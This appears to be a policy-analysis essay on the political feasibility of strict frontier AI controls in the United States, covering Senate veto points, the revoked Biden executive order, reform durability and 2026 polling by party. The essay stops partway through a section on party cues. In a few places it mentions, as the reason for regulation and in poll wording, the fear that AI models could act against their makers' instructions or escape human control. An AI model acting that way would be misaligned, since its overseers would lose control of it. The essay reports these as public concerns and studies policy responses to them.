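# The political feasibility of strict frontier AI controls in the United States

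## What counts as strict control of frontier AI, and what makes a policy politically feasible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through specialised chips in data centres, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models.

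Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed legal limits on frontier AI development because they fear that very capable models could help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, or could act against their makers' instructions. The proposals range from requiring developers to report test results to banning further training. A proposal's political feasibility is separate from its wisdom, since Congress can reject good rules and sometimes leaves bad ones in place for decades.

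### The forms of control

The table goes roughly from mild to strict.

| Form of control | What it forbids, and to whom |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer may not keep specified facts, such as safety-test results or serious accidents, from the government or the public. |
| Liability | A developer or seller may not leave victims to pay for harm that its model causes. |
| Independent audits | A developer may not rely on its own word about its safety practices; outsiders must check them. |
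| Pre-release review | A developer may not release a model before government or independent testers have examined it (a voluntary scheme forbids nothing). |
| Emergency shutdown powers | A developer or data-centre operator may not keep a model running after the government orders it off. |
| Licensing | A developer may not train or release a model above some threshold without the government's permission. |
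| Compute limits and chip tracking | A developer may not train with more than a set amount of compute; a chip owner may not move or resell chips without reporting it. |
| Limits on open-weight release | A developer may not publish the weights of a model above some threshold. |
| Moratorium | Nobody may carry on the halted activity, such as training larger models, until a date passes or conditions are met. |
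| Public ownership | A private company may not own or build frontier models; a public body does so instead. |

Strict containment covers binding legal or physical limits on who may build, release, copy or run frontier AI. It excludes disclosure, liability and audits, since a company that accepts them can still build and sell what it likes. Required pre-release review is a borderline case, and the forms below it in the table count as strict containment. Under review, a company must wait while testers examine the model but then decides for itself whether to release it, whereas under licensing it can't release the model until the government approves.

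The ranking is approximate because the same rule restricts some firms more than others. A ban on publishing model weights is close to a moratorium for a company whose whole strategy is to give them away, but it doesn't restrict a company that only sells access over the internet. A rule's strictness also depends as much on its threshold as on its type. A licensing law that covers only models larger than any that exist today is, for now, milder than an audit rule that covers every developer.

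### Enactment, enforcement and durability

"Feasible" can mean that a policy can be enacted, that it can be enforced, or that it can last. Enactment gives a rule legal force. Enforcement depends on whether officials can detect a breach and act on it, which takes staff, money and technical knowledge. A policy is durable if it is still in force and enforced after the government that made it has changed.

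A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Patashnik and Zelizer point out in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Congress often writes symbolic laws, which let members show support for a popular cause without facing the consequences of real change. These laws pass the test of enactment but no later test. Other laws have a serious purpose but are assigned to an agency poorly placed to carry them out. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the federal housing department had the support of courts and campaigners for efforts to end residential segregation, but it lacked independence within the government and made little progress, while the commission on job discrimination succeeded. Opponents can also defeat a law without repealing it, by cutting off a programme's funding or passing a later law that makes the earlier one ineffective.

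Concessions that help a law pass can also weaken it afterwards. Model Cities, a 1960s urban renewal programme, began as a plan to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. By the time it passed, the same total sum was open to 227 congressional districts. The shares were too small to matter to any district, and the programme was merged into another funding stream a few years later. In an AI law, the equivalent concessions would probably be exemptions, each of which would win votes but leave fewer models covered.

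### The veto points in Washington

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a bill or rule. A federal statute must pass the House, pass the Senate and win the president's signature. The Senate is usually the hardest stage to pass, because its rules set no general limit on debate, so a minority can filibuster a bill to keep it from ever coming to a vote. Ending a filibuster takes three fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*. Senators can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The threat of a filibuster is often enough to stop or change a bill, because the majority leader may leave it off the schedule, or its sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid the fight.

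The Senate needs only a simple majority to pass nominations and budget measures and, in effect, to change the 60-vote rule itself. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, reports that the Democrats, who will hold 56 seats from January 2027, are split over changing the rule. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) notes that abolishing it might achieve little before 2029 anyway, because President Trump could still veto bills passed by a bare majority.

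Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* counts 2,596 vetoes up to December 2024 and 112 overrides, about 4 percent. The rate is higher for bills that fund the government. Congress had overridden 12 of 83 vetoes of these bills by July 2019, about 14 percent, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*. This gives some support to the practice of attaching contested measures to bills that must pass. Until January 2029, a binding federal statute on frontier AI needs either the president's agreement or a large bloc of his own party voting against him.

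The same obstacles protect a law once it exists, since its opponents need 60 senators and the president's signature to repeal it, while a president can revoke an executive order alone.

### Executive orders, and the fate of Biden's

An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mostly to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a legal guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A president who wants to license AI models therefore has to find an existing statute that grants the power to do so. Procedure is hardly an obstacle. By custom, the budget office and then the Justice Department review a draft, but these steps come from an order that President Kennedy issued in 1962, and presidents have skipped them without legal consequence.

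A successor can revoke an order just as easily. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one small example through four presidencies. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order within weeks of taking office, George W. Bush restored the requirement, and Obama revoked it again.

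President Biden's order on AI was also undone, after less than fifteen months. He signed it on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Biden based this disclosure requirement, the mildest form of control, on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Another order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review every policy, regulation and action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

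The AI reporting rules failed the durability test because they rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke without a vote in Congress. A stricter control in the same form would have been just as easy to remove. Trump's order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda together, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the opposition was real, but the repeal doesn't prove that Americans reject reporting rules for AI.

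### States and courts

States can regulate AI when Congress is deadlocked. Each can regulate companies that do business within its borders, and a large state's rule can shape a product nationwide because developers would rather build one version than a different one for each state. Congress can respond with preemption, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, but a preemption bill faces the same filibuster as any other. A president acting alone can have the Justice Department sue a state, or try to attach conditions to federal money, but cannot repeal the state's law.

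Courts review a policy after enactment, when someone sues. The leading case on presidential action is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Judges still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. Richards notes that litigants cannot directly challenge a president's order under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they can challenge what an agency does to carry it out. They can also argue that a rule violates the First Amendment. That argument threatens licensing and limits on open-weight release more than liability, because blocking publication in advance looks like a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.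 Its strength depends largely on whether judges treat a model's weights as expression.

### Why some reforms last and others unravel

*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) studies durability by following widely praised American reforms through the years after Congress passed them. In Patashnik's phrase, the reforms that survive "re-configure the political dynamic". *Reinventing Reform*, a review by Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's overhaul of government, describes the cases. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed tax breaks for the few in exchange for lower rates for the many. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 further changes to the tax code, many of them undoing the reform, because members still had the same reasons to hand out favours. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress had abolished the agency that shielded airlines from competition, leaving no agency to restore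 the old arrangement.

The quickest collapse was that of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which extended health cover for the elderly and charged the better-off among them an extra premium. Wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had, and opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would owe the maximum of $800. Patashnik and Zelizer write that support fell even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most. Although the law had passed overwhelmingly, Congress repealed it about a year later.

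These cases draw on the idea of policy feedback, which is that a policy, once in place, changes the politics around it. It can do this by giving people resources and by changing how they see themselves and the government. Social Security did both, and helped make pensioners the most politically active age group in the country. A restriction on AI is at a disadvantage because it gives nobody direct payments. Its benefit, preventing accidents, is spread thinly over everyone and is invisible when the policy works, while its cost falls on a few rich companies that will keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. Patashnik and Zelizer think such laws can last, and cite the Clean Air Act as one that did. When such laws last, it is usually because they created new institutions or gave some group a financial stake in keeping them. For frontier AI, that group might be professional auditors and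 testers, or large developers that have already paid to comply and want their rivals to pay too.

The timing of a law's passage also affects how long it lasts. A disaster helps a law win votes, but opponents can later argue that the emergency is over, a weakness that Patashnik and Zelizer saw in the Dodd-Frank financial rules of 2010. They also cite two findings by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan that have opposite implications for any AI statute passed in 2027 or 2028. Laws tend to keep their original form longer if one party held both Congress and the presidency when they passed, which will not be the case in either year. But laws that drew fewer opposing votes are also amended less often, and a bill acceptable to a Democratic Congress and a Republican president should draw fewer than a party-line bill.

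Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), examines reforms that provoke a backlash. SoRelle's (2025) review, also titled *Countermobilization*, describes Patashnik's three conditions for a sustained backlash. People need a motive, usually the sense that a policy takes something from them; means, such as money and organisation; and opportunities, which are plentiful in American government because a group that loses in one place can look for a friendlier official in another. Frontier developers have the means and the opportunities, and stricter rules give them a stronger motive. A control that also takes a tool away from people who already use it, as a ban on running open-weight models would, gives a motive to a much larger group.

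SoRelle doubts that all of this should be called backlash. She sees lobbying against a costly rule as normal company behaviour, and would consider reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. The distinction is useful for AI because quiet lobbying and popular anger call for different defences, though either can defeat a law.

### The public as a thermostat

Voters who wanted a policy may want less of it once they have it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, put this in a simple equation:

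$$R = P^* - P$$

Here $P^*$ is the amount of a policy that the public prefers, $P$ is the amount it has, and $R$ is its demand for more. If $P$ rises and $P^*$ doesn't change, $R$ falls. Christopher Wlezien tested this on American surveys from 1973 to 1991 that asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share, then compared its yearly change with what Congress had appropriated. A 1 percent rise in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points. For a group of five social programmes, the effect was in the same direction but much weaker, at about 0.18 points.

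Applied to AI, the model implies that public demand for more regulation will drop after Congress regulates, even if nothing goes wrong, though this need not become a demand for repeal. Suppose the public prefers a strictness of 6 on a scale of 10 and current law is at 2. After a law that moves policy to 5, people would still want slightly stricter rules, but after a moratorium that moves it to 9, they would want looser ones. The preferred level, $P^*$, can also change. Wlezien found that Americans wanted more defence spending when their dislike of the Soviet Union grew, and a serious AI accident could similarly raise $P^*$ and cancel the drop in demand.

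It is uncertain how well the thermostatic model fits AI. Wlezien expected it to hold where policy is clear and matters to the public. It performed poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, which was the closest area to technology policy in his data. He thought people who know little about a policy were more likely to follow a party's position. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, limits the model to partisan issues and finds other patterns for nonpartisan issues and long cultural shifts. The model also depends on news coverage. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say the public learns which way policy is heading from television and newspapers. An obscure reporting rule may therefore cause no public reaction, whereas a moratorium would get prominent news coverage.

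A poll question about whether the government should do more to control AI measures $R$, the gap between how much control people want and how much they think exists. A large majority for "more" can mean that the public wants very strict rules, or only that it believes there are hardly any.

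## Which controls do Republicans, Democrats and independents say they support?

Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats tell pollsters they want more control over AI. Fewer pollsters have asked which controls people want, and the answers depend heavily on which options the poll offers.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of them thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which makes the result more reliable than those of polls that rely on internet volunteers. But the question was only about pace, and people who think AI is developing too fast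 may not want a law to slow it.

### Regulation in general

Three polls in 2026 asked about AI regulation without saying what kind, and 61 percent of Republicans were in favour in each. Support among Democrats was lower, at 56 percent, in Vanderbilt University's poll of 1,032 adults from February 20 to 23, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. In October, Democrats were well ahead of Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts support for more regulation at 74 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 80 percent of Democrats favoured stricter government regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

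Democratic support may have grown during the year, but the questions and samples differ too much to be sure. Navigator's overall figure is better evidence of a trend. In October, 66 percent of its respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025.

Support stays high when the question mentions a tradeoff. Fox News had a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly survey 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, 2026. In that survey, 83 percent of Democrats, 82 percent of independents and 77 percent of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. There, 88 percent of Democrats and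 79 percent of both Republicans and independents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

None of these questions separates a voter who wants companies to publish their test results from one who wants to halt all training.

### Support by form of control

The AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked the most detailed questions on specific controls. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from volunteer web panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording and the results by party. Many of the questions include an argument from each side, which makes them a harder test of support than simply asking whether people support a policy, although the institute chose the arguments.

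The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports an earlier poll, conducted from January 17 to 21, that asked 2,830 likely voters some of the same questions. That sample may not be national, because its result on mandatory safeguards (81 percent preferred them, and 8 percent preferred no regulation) is identical to the one that the institute's *New Polling* reports for toss-up House districts. Differences between the January and June results are therefore weak evidence that national opinion changed.

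| Form of control | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for serious harm | 74% | 67% | 64% | AI Policy Institute, January |
| Safety tests required before release | 72% | 72% | 69% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Required government review, over voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 62% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 63% | AI Policy Institute, June |
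| Guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | 86% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware | 61% | 72% | 59% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 79% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 60% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| The same ban, over mandatory safeguards | 26% | 18% | 19% | AI Policy Institute, June |
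| Compute limits, limits on open-weight release, public ownership | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | AI Policy Institute, June |

The margin of error is 4.2 points for the whole June sample but about 7 points for each party's voters, since each party supplied only about 350 people. Differences between the parties of less than about 10 points therefore don't mean much. By that standard, Democrats and Republicans agree on most items in the table. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, gives the widest partisan gap as 11 points, on export controls, but the institute's toplines show a 17-point gap on whether a temporary ban is better than no regulation.

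### Disclosure, liability and audits

The mildest controls are very popular. In a poll of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, by the polling firm Verasight, 89 percent said AI companies should have to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, and the same share supported independent review before a system is deployed (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute found that 68 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of independents supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks to the government.

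In January, the AI Policy Institute asked about holding companies legally responsible when their models are used to cause serious harm, such as through bioweapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. About two thirds of Republicans and three quarters of Democrats were in favour, even though the question included a warning about frivolous lawsuits. The institute also asked about reducing liability for companies that voluntarily test their models and pass, which would be easier for companies to accept. This was about 10 points less popular overall, with support from 58 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents.

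Americans prefer to have independent experts check AI systems. Gallup found that 72 percent of adults thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for the companies themselves. Navigator Research reports that Americans most trust independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority supported requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if development slows. That finding comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, taken from September 24 to 27, 2026.

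### Testing and review before release

The same preference may explain an odd pattern in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release had the support of 72 percent of both Democrats and Republicans. Support for having government experts test models for national security risks was 65 percent among Republicans and only 56 percent among Democrats. The second proposal is milder in one respect, since the institute described it as cooperation between the government and the companies. Democrats may have liked it less because the Trump administration would run the tests.

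Most voters want review to be compulsory. When the institute asked whether companies should be required to submit their most advanced models or be allowed to decide for themselves, 65 percent chose the requirement and 22 percent chose to let companies decide. The requirement led by wide margins among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The question didn't say what would happen if a model failed. Voters may have assumed that the company couldn't release it, though under the first section's definition of review, it could.

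Majorities of all three groups also support a permanent federal testing body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, exists only by executive action. The institute told respondents that a future administration could weaken or eliminate the center, then asked whether Congress should establish it by law. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats, 66 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of independents were in favour. Support was lower among independents because more of them were unsure (29 percent, about twice the share in either party). Only 13 percent were opposed.

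Other polls have found support for a stronger government body. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* described a large survey in which battleground voters overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency for AI and a government-designed safety test.

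The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland probably ran that survey. The program questioned 19,564 adults in competitive states and House districts from May 27 to July 1. Its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers chose policies that had won support from both parties in earlier national surveys. The survey is good evidence that this support extends to the places that decide elections, but it was not designed to find policies on which the parties disagree.

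Respondents in the earlier surveys also read a briefing and weighed arguments for and against each policy. In the AI questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), they read that some experts fear highly autonomous programs "could become uncontrollable by humans", and then read about experts with other views. This method shows what people think after some study, but most voters will never read that much about AI policy.

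### Licensing and shutdown powers

The poll question closest to licensing is older, from about 2024. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* reports that 80 percent of voters, given four approaches, preferred one in which a government board must certify that a company has accounted for extreme risks before the company can release a model. The option also included general security standards, so some voters may have chosen it for those.

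The institute's June comparison with new drugs also comes close, because a drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But the option that respondents chose mentioned only a "formal review process", not a government power to refuse approval.

In Verasight's poll, 80 percent of adults would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and only 6 percent were strongly opposed. Blocking releases is also one of the main powers of a licensing agency, but under licensing a model stays off the market until the developer has satisfied the government, whereas Verasight's wording requires someone to find a risk first. A poll would test support for licensing more fairly if it explained this difference and mentioned the delay and cost to ordinary users.

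In an AI Policy Institute poll, 86 percent agreed that there "should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". This is weaker evidence of support for shutdown powers than the figure suggests, because the question included no opposing argument and didn't say who would control the switch. The institute acknowledges that the question also specified no mechanism, and lists several possibilities, from cutting off customers' access to a model to cutting the power to a data centre. A switch controlled by the company itself would fit the wording, so the poll doesn't show whether Republicans or Democrats would let a president order a private company to turn off a model that millions of people use.

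### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Americans lean towards a slowdown, though many have no firm view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, and about a third were unsure or didn't answer (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A few days later, nearly eight in ten people in the Quinnipiac poll favoured slowing or stopping AI development to better understand the safety risks, according to Claims Journal. That figure may be higher because the question gave a reason for the slowdown. Neither poll necessarily shows support for a moratorium, since some AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time and respondents could have been endorsing a voluntary one.

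The AI Policy Institute asked about a law that would ban building AI systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being", until research had proved that they would be safe. It first asked respondents to choose between this ban and no regulation, under which only users would be responsible for illegal acts. Respondents preferred the ban by 63 percent to 17, with majorities in both parties and among independents.

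It then compared the same ban with mandatory safeguards, which would let companies keep building more powerful models but require them to prevent extreme risks, such as models helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Support for the ban fell to 21 percent, while 66 percent chose the safeguards. The ban lost 47 points among Democrats, 38 among Republicans and 41 among independents. The January results were nearly the same, with 62 percent supporting the ban in the first comparison and 22 percent in the second, which suggests that the wording has a large and repeatable effect.

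Most voters would support a ban if Congress did nothing and they saw no other remedy. But opponents of a moratorium could offer safeguards instead, and most of the ban's supporters among the institute's respondents preferred safeguards when given that choice. About a fifth of voters would still prefer a ban. They come from both parties, so a moratorium would lack majority support in either one.

In the June survey, 84 percent of Democrats, 83 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of independents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This shows broad approval of a principle, but the 21 percent who chose a ban over safeguards are a better guide to support for a legal halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The survey presented the statement without an opposing argument and left open who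 would judge the demonstration. A company could agree with the statement and go on training models, on the grounds that its next one won't be smarter than humans or that its controls are good enough.

### Compute limits, open weights and public ownership

The June survey had no questions on capping the compute used in training, stopping developers from publishing model weights, or public ownership of frontier AI, and its closest questions are poor substitutes. For example, 72 percent of Republicans supported export controls, which restrict the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversary nations. That support is weak evidence of how Republicans would react to a cap on training at home, which would hold back American companies as well as foreign rivals.

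The AI Policy Institute also asked about requiring developers to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. Support was 65 percent among Democrats, 71 percent among Republicans and 74 percent among independents. Developers that keep their weights secret could comply by improving their security, but those that release their weights publicly could not keep them from foreign governments. The question didn't mention this conflict, so the results don't show support for a ban on open-weight release.

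The parties do divide over limits on building data centres, which would indirectly slow the growth of compute. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69 percent of Democrats, 55 percent of independents and 43 percent of Republicans supported such limits, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. Many respondents probably had electricity bills or noise in mind, so the figures are a poor measure of opinion on the size of training runs.

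### Where the parties agree and where they part

The parties are closest on broad aims. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation as highly important. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three.

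The parties are now about equally concerned about AI because concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, used Pew Research Center surveys, including one of 5,023 adults in June 2025. They found that 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 31 percent in 2021. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats, but their figure had fallen 9 points since 2023, to 50 percent.

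In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans supported a complete ban on state AI laws. The most common answer in each party was that states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law.

Republicans and Democrats are more divided over environmental harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call minimising it highly important, while Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with China. But a 2025 poll by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found a gap of only 13 points in concern about AI's environmental impact, smaller than for any other industry in the poll (*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*).

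Opinion on working with other countries depends on how the question is worded. Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting alone. Balara reports that about six in ten Democrats chose coordination, about six in ten Republicans chose acting alone, and independents were evenly split. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, which it compared to international agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. Republicans favoured these by 49 percent to 33, close to the 55 percent support among Democrats. Some Republican voters who would oppose an international regulator might therefore support a treaty that leaves American officials in charge of enforcement.

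Republicans and Democrats also differ in how much they trust the government to regulate AI well. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to do so, 54 percent compared with a third.

In a CBS News poll from May 13 to 15, 2026, 67 percent of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026). Most Democrats and independents shared that doubt, while Republicans were divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

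Partisans may trust the government more when their own party runs it. If so, Republican trust would fall and Democratic trust would rise under a Democratic president. This shift would affect support for licensing more than support for independent audits, because the officials making licensing decisions would be distrusted by one party's voters.

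## How far do the polls predict political behaviour?

Pollsters record what people say when asked about AI. Members of Congress need to know whether voters will reward or punish them for their actions on it, which is harder to measure. Majority support for regulation may not produce a law if supporters care more about other issues, dislike the costs, distrust whoever would enforce the rules, or change their minds once their party's leaders take a side. The size of the majority also depends partly on the question asked.

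### Salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. Navigator Research measures it by asking people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share who picked AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the largest growth of any issue in the survey that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent).

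Voters asked to name five top issues may include secondary concerns. Between May 29 and June 3, the magazine The Argument (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two, and only 6 percent named AI. In the same poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but almost all of them, a quarter of all respondents, left AI out of their top two. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who work at the magazine, argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

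Focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) support that explanation. The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and participants saw the risks as conjecture. The second script replaced those names with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It was much more persuasive, although most participants had never heard of the incident. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would react this way, and the researchers were looking for messages that would build support for regulation. Still, the result suggests that AI could quickly become a more important issue to voters after a serious accident.

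Low salience is a bigger problem for strict controls than for mild ones. Congress can put a reporting rule into a larger bill without much public attention, because companies have little reason to fight it. Companies would fight a licensing law, and a senator who defies their lobbyists needs some confidence that voters will notice. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That preference may have little effect on a voter who chooses mainly on the cost of living.

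### The price of slowing down

Poll questions about AI safety often leave out the tradeoffs. Politico's September 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults included one, the risk of losing ground to other countries. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

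The poll also asked whether development should pause or continue. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives the results by 2024 presidential vote.

| View in Politico's poll | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| Development should continue because of the potential benefits | 28% | 40% |

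Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. Most people in both groups thought the danger was real, so persuading more Republicans of the danger won't necessarily lead them to accept a pause.

In the same week, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation. The two polls are compatible because "innovation" is so vague that people can rank it second without giving up anything they value, while falling behind China is a specific loss.

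The China argument is weaker when people rate each aim separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly under half of adults said competing with China should be a highly important aim of AI policy, far fewer than said the same of human control. But many Americans already think their country is behind. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many people said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. Opponents of a moratorium could use that belief to argue that the country must not delay. This argument applies less to a testing requirement, which delays a model's release without stopping the company from training the next one.

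### Trust in the regulator

Voters can support a rule but object to the body that would enforce it. In October, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Nearly half (48 percent) picked independent experts, a third picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, 21 percent picked AI companies, and 21 percent picked an international organisation. Seventeen percent trusted nobody on the list. Support for a bipartisan AI agency in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll therefore looks less solid, since many people who approve of creating an agency apparently wouldn't count it among the regulators they trust most.

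Partisans also appear to trust the government more when their own party runs it. In a study with USAFacts, which publishes government data, AP-NORC (2026) asked about trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in this information rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. Trust in an agency's information isn't the same as trust in its licensing decisions, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how much partisans would trust a licensing agency.

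Distrust of the current government could raise or lower support for regulation. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the administration and Congress were taking AI risks too lightly. These voters might want Congress to act, or they might hesitate to give more power to officials they consider careless.

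An experiment offers some evidence for the first possibility. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed people in the United States and six other countries in December 2025. Respondents judged hypothetical proposals that differed in their aim (innovation or safety), in who would govern AI (public bodies or private companies) and in whether the rules would be national or international. Varying several features at once, known as a conjoint design, lets researchers estimate how much each one matters. Respondents tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. This suggests that people who distrust the government don't generally want to leave AI governance to the industry. However, the strength of that preference varied by country, and the hypothetical public bodies had no record or party ties for respondents to consider.

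### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that moves its voters' opinions. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the content of AI policies but not who endorsed them, so their results describe opinion without party cues.

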